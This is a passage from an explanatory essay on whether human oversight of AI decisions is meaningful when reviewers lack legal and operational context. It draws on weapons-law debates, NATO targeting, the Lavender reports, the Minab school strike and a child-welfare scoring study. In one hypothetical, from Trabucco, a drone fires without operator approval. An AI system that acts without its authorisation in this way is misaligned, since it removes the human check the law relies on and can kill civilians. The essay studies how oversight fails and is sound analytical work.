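# Can human oversight of AI be meaningful when the overseer lacks the legal and operational context?

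## What human control means and why context matters

Many laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) require a person to keep control of what a machine does. When legislators, regulators and armed forces allow software to recommend a benefit cut, a diagnosis or an air strike, they commonly require a person to approve the recommendation, watch the system at work, or at least be able to stop it. Lawyers, psychologists and military ethicists disagree about how much this requirement achieves, and much of their disagreement is about what that person knows.

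Suppose software recommends stopping a welfare claimant's payments, and an official can approve or reject the recommendation. If the official approves it, a human has formally made the decision, but the approval is meaningful only if the official knows whether the records match the claimant's actual circumstances, which data the software used and where it tends to go wrong, what the benefit rules say about such a case, and whether the office really lets staff reject recommendations. An army officer reviewing a building that software has marked as a target needs much the same knowledge, including what is in the building now, who might be walking past it, what the law of armed conflict allows, and who has the authority to refuse.

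### Control, oversight and the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the field's untidy vocabulary to the Tower of Babel. Human control is the power to determine or change what a system does, before or while it acts. A bank manager who sets the largest loan that software may approve on its own has control, even on a day when no one intervenes in any loan. The crew of the Reaper, an armed drone that British forces flew by remote link, also had control. The UK government told parliament in 2012 that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew, in a statement reproduced in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British NGO concerned with weapons law.

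Human oversight means monitoring a system and stepping in when needed, without making every decision. Baum and Laux describe a safety operator who follows a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard while the robots find their own way and pick their own items. Similarly, a ship's automatic anti-missile system reacts to its own sensors, while the crew is responsible for understanding those sensors and deciding where and for how long they run. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while those systems are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

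Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight more sharply than most. They reserve "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, such as a programmed limit, a shutdown procedure or a required human approval. They use "oversight" for management and policy work, or for what happens afterwards, such as an audit, an appeal or an accident report. A person monitoring the system live is a borderline case, whom they class as an overseer who can trigger control. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often serves to find them, repair them, or give somebody a reason to prevent the next one. They conclude, importantly for any law on the subject, that oversight meant to prevent harm always depends on control, because noticing a fault changes nothing unless somebody can act.

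In an example from Manheim and Homewood, an inspector at the end of an automated production line rejects bad items. Management can describe the inspector either as an overseer who corrects the line's output or as part of a single system that includes the line. Manheim and Homewood ask only that management state clearly which method it relies on and how that method is meant to work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation that gets this wrong can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

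A person can also be "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux replace this metaphor with a causal test of whether the system would still produce its decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A judge who reads a software-generated risk score before ruling on parole is in the loop, because there is no ruling without the judge. The warehouse operator is on the loop. A car can combine both arrangements if it waits for the driver to confirm a lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. Emergency braking fits neither, because it is over before the driver could react.

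A 2011 doctrine note from the British Ministry of Defence describes a military example of a gate, in which an unmanned aircraft searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. If the aircraft attacked by default and the supervisor could only call it off, the control would be a switch instead.

Being in the loop gives a reviewer more causal power over decisions, but it does not necessarily protect people better. A reviewer who must approve every decision but does so without judging is necessary to the process, yet oversees nothing on Baum and Laux's definition. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval in the loop is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it degrades into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows.

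### Operational and legal context

The operational context of a system's action is who and what it affects, what has changed, what came before and what follows. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a welfare example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Software that checks eligibility may process a claim from someone whose income records conflict with the declared income, or whose hardship appears in no document, and somebody then has to find out what happened. In war, the missing facts can change within seconds. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, fears autonomous weapons will fail to tell a soldier who is still fighting from one who is wounded or wants to surrender, because they cannot read "contextual signals"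 as a human does.

The legal context consists of the rules that apply to the decision, who may apply them, and who is accountable for the result. For an attack, the rules come from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Article 36 points out that nobody can say in general when harm becomes excessive, so a commander has to make a moral judgement each time.

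In a civilian example, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when an override was proper, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

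An adviser in that position could know a job seeker well and still not know whether she was allowed to change the category. Conversely, a lawyer at headquarters may know every rule on targeting but see only the target's coordinates. Article 14 of the AI Act lists five abilities that overseers need: to understand the system's capacities and limits, to stay alert to the habit of over-relying on it, to interpret its output, to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system. All five concern the system, and the list does not mention the facts of the case the overseer is reviewing.

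How much context a human overseer needs depends on why the overseer is there, and legislators have several reasons for including one. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three in the literature that bear on fairness: a human may catch errors and bias, can answer for the outcome as a machine cannot, and may take account of the individual. Their example of the third is a teacher who talks to a failing student and learns of a learning disability, an undiagnosed mental health issue or siblings who need care at home. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine kinds of role, from correcting errors and protecting dignity to what they call "warm body" roles.

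Some of these purposes demand more of the overseer than others. Catching an error requires enough knowledge to recognise one, and respecting a person requires time to hear them out. But an organisation can nominally keep someone answerable by recording a name, even if the named person knows nothing about the decision. A rule that requires a human only for accountability therefore gives the weakest assurance that anyone understood the decision.

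### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The demand for more than nominal human control can be traced fairly precisely to two British government statements that Article 36 compared. In its 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described an aircraft that reports to a supervisor. It added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". These statements are hard to reconcile unless "human control" means very little.

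In an April 2013 paper, the NGO Article 36 argued that the phrase "human control" means very little on its own. Nobody envisages a weapon that operates without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so any weapon would satisfy a pledge of human control. Article 36 therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three requirements. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects in that place. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. The phrase "individual attacks" matters too, because in Article 36's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about target, context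 and effects.

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" and notes that many states had already welcomed it as a basis for discussion. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing for diplomats in Geneva by the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, reduces the idea to two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who simply presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense.

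Under that second premise, control depends partly on what the user understands. Roff and Moyes treat technology as a tool for translating a user's intent into outcomes in a particular setting, and they conclude that the user must understand the outcome sought, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. A user who lacks any of these can still operate the technology but can no longer predict what it will do. Roff and Moyes place the necessary judgement at the tactical level, in each individual attack, but Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, argues that people exercise much of the control earlier, when they choose and approve targets.

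Roff and Moyes regard the word "meaningful" mainly as a marker that governments still have to define the kind of control they want. Other scholars and organisations have since offered competing lists of what meaningful control should include.

### Two objections, and what would support them

Critics raise two objections to relying on human control as a safeguard, and the two are easily confused. The context objection is that the person whom a law or an order puts in control often knows too little about the situation, or about the rules that govern it, to judge what the system is doing. For example, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Anews's *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

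The objection to the wording is that "meaningful human control" states an aim without specifying what an engineer should build, what an operator should do or what a court should punish.

Either objection can hold without the other. Under Article 14, a deployer of certain remote biometric identification systems may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector can check whether two people did so, but both may know nothing about the person on the screen beyond the picture. The same sentence also requires them to have the necessary "competence, training and authority", which is harder to check. Conversely, a commander who has studied a village for months, with a legal adviser at hand, may exercise excellent control under a policy whose only commitment is that humans will stay in charge, though nobody could tell from that policy whether a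 more careless colleague had broken it.

Evidence for the context objection has to come from how reviewers perform. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests tracking how many errors operators detect and how often they override the system, and regularly planting anomalies to see whether operators notice. The planted anomalies matter most because the tester already knows the right answer, whereas a low override rate may mean either that the system is very good or that operators aren't checking. A direct test of the objection would give some reviewers fuller information about the case than others. If the better-informed group caught clearly more of the errors, lack of context was the problem.

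Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of oversight when nothing better is available. In a hypothetical case, reviewers see half of all decisions, spot 40 per cent of the errors in them and correct 90 per cent of those they spot. They would then correct 18 per cent of all errors (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18), assuming errors are equally common in unreviewed decisions. Better knowledge of the case would mostly raise the detection rate. It would do little for reviewers who see too few cases or have no power to change the decisions.

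A bad approval is not by itself evidence that the overseer lacked context. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices, many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS judges that they had, in theory, both the power and the understanding to override the system, and it blames targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. It borrows from Sterz and colleagues four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to use both, and fitting intentions. An overseer who lacks context fails the information condition, whereas Robodebt mostly failed on intentions. The Polish case involved both problems, and the EDPS's summary doesn't show how many of the advisers' mistakes better information alone would have prevented.

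To support the objection to the wording, critics would need to show that it fails in use. Vagueness is not enough, because humanitarian law already contains terms that its treaties do not define, among them "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", as UNIDIR observed. The failure could take several forms: inspectors with the same facts might reach opposite verdicts on one system, engineers might be unable to derive a specification from the text, or years might pass without any authority establishing a breach. For the AI Act, nobody can gather evidence about enforcement yet because, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes, the oversight duty takes effect only on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other. In the meantime, Manheim and Homewood complain, the task of defining oversight has fallen to standards bodies.

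The debate over human control is older in weapons law. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that in November 2026, more than thirteen years after Article 36's paper, a conference in Geneva gave governments two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. This delay offers only limited support for the wording objection, because the United States, Russia and Israel had signalled before the conference that they would oppose binding rules, and a government that does not want to be bound has no more reason to accept a precise text than a vague one.

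## Where the decisions are made before a human presses the button

Merel Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, found that the person at the weapon often decides very little, because other people have already chosen what to attack, why, and with which bomb. Roff and Moyes consider the user's understanding very important, but if Ekelhof is right, a pilot's ignorance may do no harm, provided that somebody earlier in the process had the missing knowledge and used it.

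For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) interviewed more than fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, commanders, legal advisers and the "targeteers" who develop targets. She also joined targeting courses and war games and watched exercises. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, and the defence ministry cleared her material for publication. Few civilians get such access, but it means her picture of how carefully armed forces work comes mostly from people who do that work.

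### Three rules, and what an attacker must know to follow them

The law of armed conflict places three duties on an attacker, and each requires different knowledge. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A building becomes a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and an attack on it offers a definite military advantage. The attacker therefore needs to know the building's current role. Ekelhof gives the example of a hospital that fighters use as a command centre. A week later, the command centre may have moved and local people may have started coming back.

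Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, applies even when the target is lawful. Judging it requires knowing roughly who is nearby, how far the blast will reach, and how much the target matters to the campaign. A pilot can rarely tell any of this from the cockpit, especially the target's importance.

Precautions are the practical steps that support the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and means available, so a commander with a month to prepare must check more than a soldier under fire.

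### How a target gets onto the list

NATO divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which overlap in practice. Before the cycle starts, the alliance's political council decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. In phase 1 the force commander turns the political aims into military tasks, and in phase 2 staff identify targets that serve them. In phase 3 staff match each target with a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, or incidental harm to civilians and their property. The commander gives final approval in phase 4 and assigns targets to units. The units plan and carry out their missions in phase 5. In phase 6 staff assess the results, which inform the next round of objectives.

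Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns phase 5. Ekelhof thinks phase 2 deserves at least as much attention, because staff effectively select the targets there. Analysts study how the enemy's systems depend on one another, which can take months. They then vet each target, checking that the intelligence is correct and that the place does what they believe it does. Next, staff validate the targets by asking whether an attack would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's aims, and what it would risk. A board that includes legal and political advisers discusses the targets, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one, for example when the intelligence is too thin. Ekelhof warns that a force that skips vetting may attack the wrong thing and break the law, and adds that target development never really finishes, because targets and their surroundings keep changing.

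### A night mission in an F-16

*Autonomous weapons*, Ekelhof's 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), follows one pilot through phase 5. She developed the argument further in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The mission is a typical case that she assembled largely from interviews, since few authors have described what aircrews do. The pilot flies an F-16 fighter to a military compound at night, through thick cloud and heavy rain, and attacks it with JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to GPS coordinates.

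At the briefing the pilot receives a target package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim point, a collateral damage estimate, a weapons recommendation and the weather forecast. The package contains other people's conclusions on all three rules. Intelligence staff and legal advisers have judged from the intelligence they collected that the compound is a military objective. Planners have judged the risk to civilians to be low as long as the crew follows the prescribed precautions, and the commander has weighed that estimate against the value of the target. A pilot on a "dynamic" mission, against a target that turns up during the operation, is told much less and may not even know what kind of target it is.

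Six steps follow, abbreviated F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding the compound mostly means flying to the area from which the bomb can reach the coordinates. Fixing a target normally means pointing the sensors at it and positively identifying it. Tonight the weather prevents this, so the pilot relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the validation at headquarters. Nobody makes a new judgement of distinction at this point. Tracking adds little, because a compound does not move.

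In the "target" step, crews usually consider the law, collateral damage and the danger to their own side. Headquarters has already done this for the compound, so the pilot just loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed at which the bomb should arrive. Since the expected civilian harm is low, commanders commonly let the pilot strike without asking again. In the "engage" step, the bomb's computer suggests when to release and the pilot presses the release switch. Satellite signals then guide the bomb to the target. In the "assess" step, the pilot can report little, so other people must collect evidence of what the bomb hit and whom it harmed.

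According to Ekelhof, the pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis. The pilot's share of the precautions consists of flying the right approach and releasing the bomb under the right conditions.

Is that meaningful human control? Pressing a switch when a computer indicates the moment is very close to the act that Article 36 refused to call control. But the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and may have heard enough to believe the attack lawful. Ekelhof writes that whether the operator controls the weapon "may be the wrong question", and she would ask instead how the military organisation ensures control over its critical targeting decisions. Her answer is distributed control, which many people and some machines share across different phases, with no single moment when somebody makes the ultimate decision. She thinks meaningful human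 control could still mark the threshold of acceptable conduct, but only if people look for it across the whole process.

Her case is awkward for supporters of a strict standard. If the person who releases the weapon must understand the target and its surroundings, a routine mission in a crewed aircraft fails the standard for reasons unrelated to autonomy. If the planners' understanding counts, the pilot's presence matters less than the weapons debate assumes, and an autonomous weapon sent to the same compound might also pass. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, accepts the second result. He concludes that armed forces may lawfully use such weapons in many situations if they follow steps like NATO's and humans still decide when and how to use them, given the conditions at the time.

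Ekelhof's complaint that proponents look only at the operator is partly unfair. In 2013, Article 36 asked that planners as well as operators have adequate information. Roff later replied, in a piece for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that human control extends beyond a single engagement to the processes and doctrines people create to manage war. But she and Moyes also wanted human judgement in each individual attack, and the F-16 pilot exercises almost none.

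### Trust along the chain

The pilot's trust can be reasonable, just as a surgeon can reasonably trust a blood bank's label without retesting the bag. But someone upstream must have done the checking, the facts must not have changed since, and news of any change must be able to reach the cockpit. The pilot cannot see changes directly through cloud and rain, so much depends on how recent the intelligence is. Ekelhof's list of what a target package typically contains does not include the date of the intelligence.

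More reviewers help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose four people in turn each catch half of the mistaken targets that reach them. If they work from separate sources, about 6 per cent of the mistakes get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625). If all four rely on the same database entry, the last three may catch nothing the first one missed, so half the mistakes would get through.

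Ekelhof cites research on US drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depends on the whole process, including planning and training, and not simply on the aircraft. That is a good reason to look beyond the operator, but it doesn't show how often others in the process have the knowledge that the operator lacks.

The same division of labour could also excuse everyone. The pilot can truthfully claim to have relied on headquarters, the commander on the staff, and the staff on a file. Ekelhof warns that new technology in the process could shift responsibility towards superiors or developers, or leave a gap in accountability if armed forces do not think through its effects first. Her concept describes who does what, but it cannot settle who ought to have known what. To settle that, an armed force has to assign each judgement to a particular role,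 along with a duty to know the facts on which the judgement depends. The commander who approves the target list comes closest to such a role, but a commander who approves hundreds of targets sees each one as a summary. Whether a court could convict that commander is a separate and harder question.

### Control over a weapon's whole life

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law at the US Naval War College, goes further back, to the people who build the weapon. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, she imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left an operator is still deliberating, and with one second left the drone fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco suggests that public discussion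 afterwards would focus on whether the operator had meaningful control, and would overlook the developers and the campaign planner who had authorised strikes in remote areas.

Trabucco divides the weapon's life into three stages. During design and development, developers choose the kind of system and set the boundaries of its behaviour. During operational planning, commanders decide whether to use it in a given place, and using it in a desert or on the open sea poses far less risk to civilians than using it in a city. Choices at these two stages affect how well anyone can supervise the third, tactical planning and engagement. For example, an operator who reads that a target is 95 per cent likely to be hostile may decide differently from one who reads that it is 5 per cent likely not to be, though the numbers are equivalent. She doubts that supervision during an engagement can be relied on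 much, because people cannot keep up with a fast machine and lose concentration when watching an idle one. She adds that requiring approval for every strike gives up much of the advantage of autonomy.

Moving control upstream gives decisions to people who cannot know the operational context of an attack that has not happened yet. A developer can program a drone not to fire near houses without knowing which road the vehicle will take. In Trabucco's example, the planner's permission depended on the place being remote. That was about to change, and only somebody watching at that moment could have acted on it. This supports Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks.

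Trabucco replies that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only compliance with its rules, and that it already requires attackers to gather information about the target. But she does not suggest that her three stages amount to meaningful control, which she calls "a moving target". Her scheme is more useful for tracing where a failure began than for judging whether a weapon is under meaningful control.

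### When software does the analyst's part

In the F-16 case, people earlier in the process made the judgements, even if the pilot did not. Ekelhof thought in 2018 that software would probably enter the process through the intelligence staff's work. A Pentagon specialist told her that intelligence personnel perform an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Each drone video feed took at least three technicians to monitor, and analysts could still process only 10 to 15 per cent of the material. The US defence department set up Project Maven in 2017 to automate part of this work, starting with software that labels what appears in the footage.

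Programs of this kind are decision-support systems, which recommend or rank options while a human formally decides. The debate on autonomous weapons largely ignored them because they don't fire weapons. Ekelhof thought this was a mistake. Software that selects what analysts see and labels it, for example as "combatant," can influence which targets reach the approved list at least as much as software that releases a weapon.

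The F-16 pilot's target package would look the same whether an analyst studied the compound for a month or accepted a software suggestion in a minute. Something similar seems to have happened higher up the Israeli chain of command. A former senior military official cited by the NZ Herald described reports to senior leaders that did not indicate whether human analysts or AI systems had produced a finding, which made the finding hard to evaluate. Commanders can end up extending their trust in people to the software without deciding to.

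Software also speeds up target approval. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites Bloomberg's report that an operator using Maven can sign off on up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, each target gets 45 seconds instead of two minutes.

### Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call published *Lavender*, the journalist Yuval Abraham's report on an Israeli program of that name. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army did not require officers to check why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising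 a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male, despite a known error rate of about 10 per cent. The sources also described strikes on marked men at home, usually at night, with their families present.

If that error rate held across the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though being on the list did not necessarily mean being attacked. A 20-second check of this kind would catch hardly any of these errors. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by Common Dreams, described a typical error in which a marked man's phone had passed to a relative or a stranger. Checking that the target is male catches that mistake only when the phone's new owner is a woman. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, lists factors that could raise a person's score, including membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequent changes of address and phone number, which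 a family fleeing bombardment might well make.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. According to the IDF's statement (2024), last updated in October 2026, Lavender is a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and a person's inclusion in it cannot be the sole basis for an attack. The statement says that an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Procedures also require a separate proportionality assessment for each strike. However, Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024) reports that Abraham's sources described an allowance of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for every junior operative. Such an allowance would settle the question of proportionality before anyone had looked at the particular attack, which the IDF denies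 doing.

The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) points out that both sides describe software that gathers data on people of interest, with a human between the software and the strike. The IDF also did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, proposes that the military describes how the process is meant to work, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks. This is plausible, because a written rule requiring independent analysis doesn't show that analysts had time to do it.

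Elliott supports the idea with the IDF's figure of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, about 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time and doubts that they could review so many targets diligently. But by his numbers, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but not rubber-stamping. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment under the article that not every target file needs a legal review, that intelligence and operations staff ought to work closely together, and that unnamed sources should be treated with caution. Elliott answered that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so few of the targets can have been urgent. Neither man could inspect the files. In The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), David Omand, a former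 head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, cautioned that Israel had given nobody independent access to the system.

Omand also remarked that if things were going wrong, humans had set the wrong rules. That fits the officers' allegation, in Elliott's summary of the press reports, that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, set the traits Lavender used to classify people and widened them in the first weeks. If so, humans had a great deal of control earlier in the process, because they decided for a whole population which traits would count towards membership of an armed group. But distinction is a judgement about a particular person or place, and a person who sets a threshold knows nothing about the individuals it will catch. That knowledge has to come from a later reviewer, which is why the dispute over 20 seconds matters.

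### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials put the dead at more than 150, including around 120 schoolchildren, and there is no final count. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and play markings in 2018.

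A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible for the attack and that it was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school was the intended point of impact. Their findings are not binding. The US State Department rejected them, and Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility.

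Most of what is known about events inside the US military comes from unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg. Its account appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). By the officials' account, the main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Planners entered the site, with its old classification, into Maven, which had by then become the military's platform for assembling and coordinating targets. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

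Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. People may have skipped a check because they believed Maven was doing it, a form of automation bias, even if Maven worked as designed. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

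According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN report describes US reliance on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas officials cited by Bloomberg stress the outdated classification. Both could be true. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show the walls and football pitch already there seven years before the strike.

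Ekelhof's targeting cycle helps locate the failure at vetting, when somebody should have asked whether the site still did what the database entry implied. The person who had noticed the changes had no part in that step. The launch crew, much like Ekelhof's F-16 pilot, had coordinates, a weapon and other people's assurance. The 2019 note fell into a kind of gap that Ekelhof had also described. A Pentagon official told her that new software was generally incompatible with existing systems and that separate commands were developing separate tools. Several years later, a larger and faster platform was combining more than 150 data inputs, but the note was still not among them.

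Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, might also have questioned the target, but none of its members reviewed the site. The team had shrunk from ten people to one after cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Such reviews were routine in recent years but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school. Commercially available images showed the pitch, so a reviewer looking for civilians would have had some evidence to find.

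In Minab, an analyst had recorded the missing context years earlier, and it was visible in satellite images that anyone could buy, but neither the note nor the images reached the people who approved the target. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, some of the context was in raw intelligence that the reviewing officer could have opened but had no duty to. The rest, such as who was now carrying a phone, may not have been recorded at all. A stricter duty on the last person in the chain might therefore have saved lives in Gaza by extending a 20-second review to an hour. The crew that launched the missiles at Minab could have spent all day on the decision and would still have had coordinates identified as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

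## What a reviewer must know to correct an AI system

A person who checks a machine's decisions can make them worse, because overturning a correct recommendation creates an error that the machine alone would not have made. Extending a 20-second review to an hour therefore helps only if the reviewer can use the hour to tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

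Let *e* be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Without review the error rate is *e*. With review it is *e*(1 − *h*) + *f*(1 − *e*), which adds the errors the reviewer missed to the errors the reviewer made. Review reduces errors only if

*h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*)

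The condition treats both kinds of error as equally bad. It also assumes that overriding a wrong output corrects it, which is true when there are only two possible answers, such as paying a benefit or stopping it.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks them all. One reviewer knows the cases, catches 70 per cent of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of the right ones. Another knows nothing about them and overrides one output in ten at random.

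| System's error rate | Reviewer | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Knows the case | 100 | 70 | 45 | 75 |
| 10% | Overrides 10% blindly | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| 2% | Knows the case | 20 | 14 | 49 | 55 |

The blind reviewer makes the results much worse because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, and random overrides hit them in that proportion. In the last row, the informed reviewer is exactly as skilled as before but nearly triples the number of errors, because a system that is wrong only 2 per cent of the time leaves few mistakes to catch and 980 right answers that could be wrongly overridden. At that error rate, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the mistakes must wrongly override fewer than about 1.4 per cent of the right outputs to reduce errors overall. Reviewers therefore need to be better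 informed as systems become more accurate.

Rare errors may also be harder to notice. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, points to the low-prevalence effect, the tendency of people to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. If so, *h* falls as the system improves, which is when the reviewer most needs it to be high.

A reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct can still reduce harm if the errors they correct are more serious. If the reviewer sees only recommendations to stop a family's benefit, and wrongly stopping a payment does *k* times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, the condition becomes *k* · *h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*). The informed reviewer in the last row then prevents more harm than they cause once *k* exceeds 3.5. Many people would set *k* higher than that for a family with no other income.

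An organisation can also send the reviewer fewer cases. If the 2 per cent system passes on only the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, and those contain 10 of its 20 errors, the informed reviewer catches 7 and introduces 4 or 5 new ones, which leaves 17 or 18 errors instead of 55. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on both the reviewers' competence and which outputs reach them. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not observe any reviewers at work. In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG also found human judgement most valuable in ambiguous cases.

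But sorting cases by the system's uncertainty helps only with errors that make the system uncertain. The database entry for the school in Minab was out of date but unambiguous, so a reviewer who received only the uncertain targets might never have seen it.

### A hotline with faulty scores

To measure *h* and *f* in a real office, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, and usually nobody does. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a rare opportunity to measure them, created by a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

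Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that used public records to predict whether the children would later be removed from home or reported again. Workers saw a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, they also saw a "mandatory" label and needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. For a time, faulty database queries fed zeros into the model in place of real figures, so some families received the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done, using data on 11,802 referrals.

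Workers sent 66 per cent of cases labelled "mandatory" for investigation, but 57 per cent when the fault had caused the label. They overrode wrong labels somewhat more often than labels in general, although doing so meant going to a supervisor.

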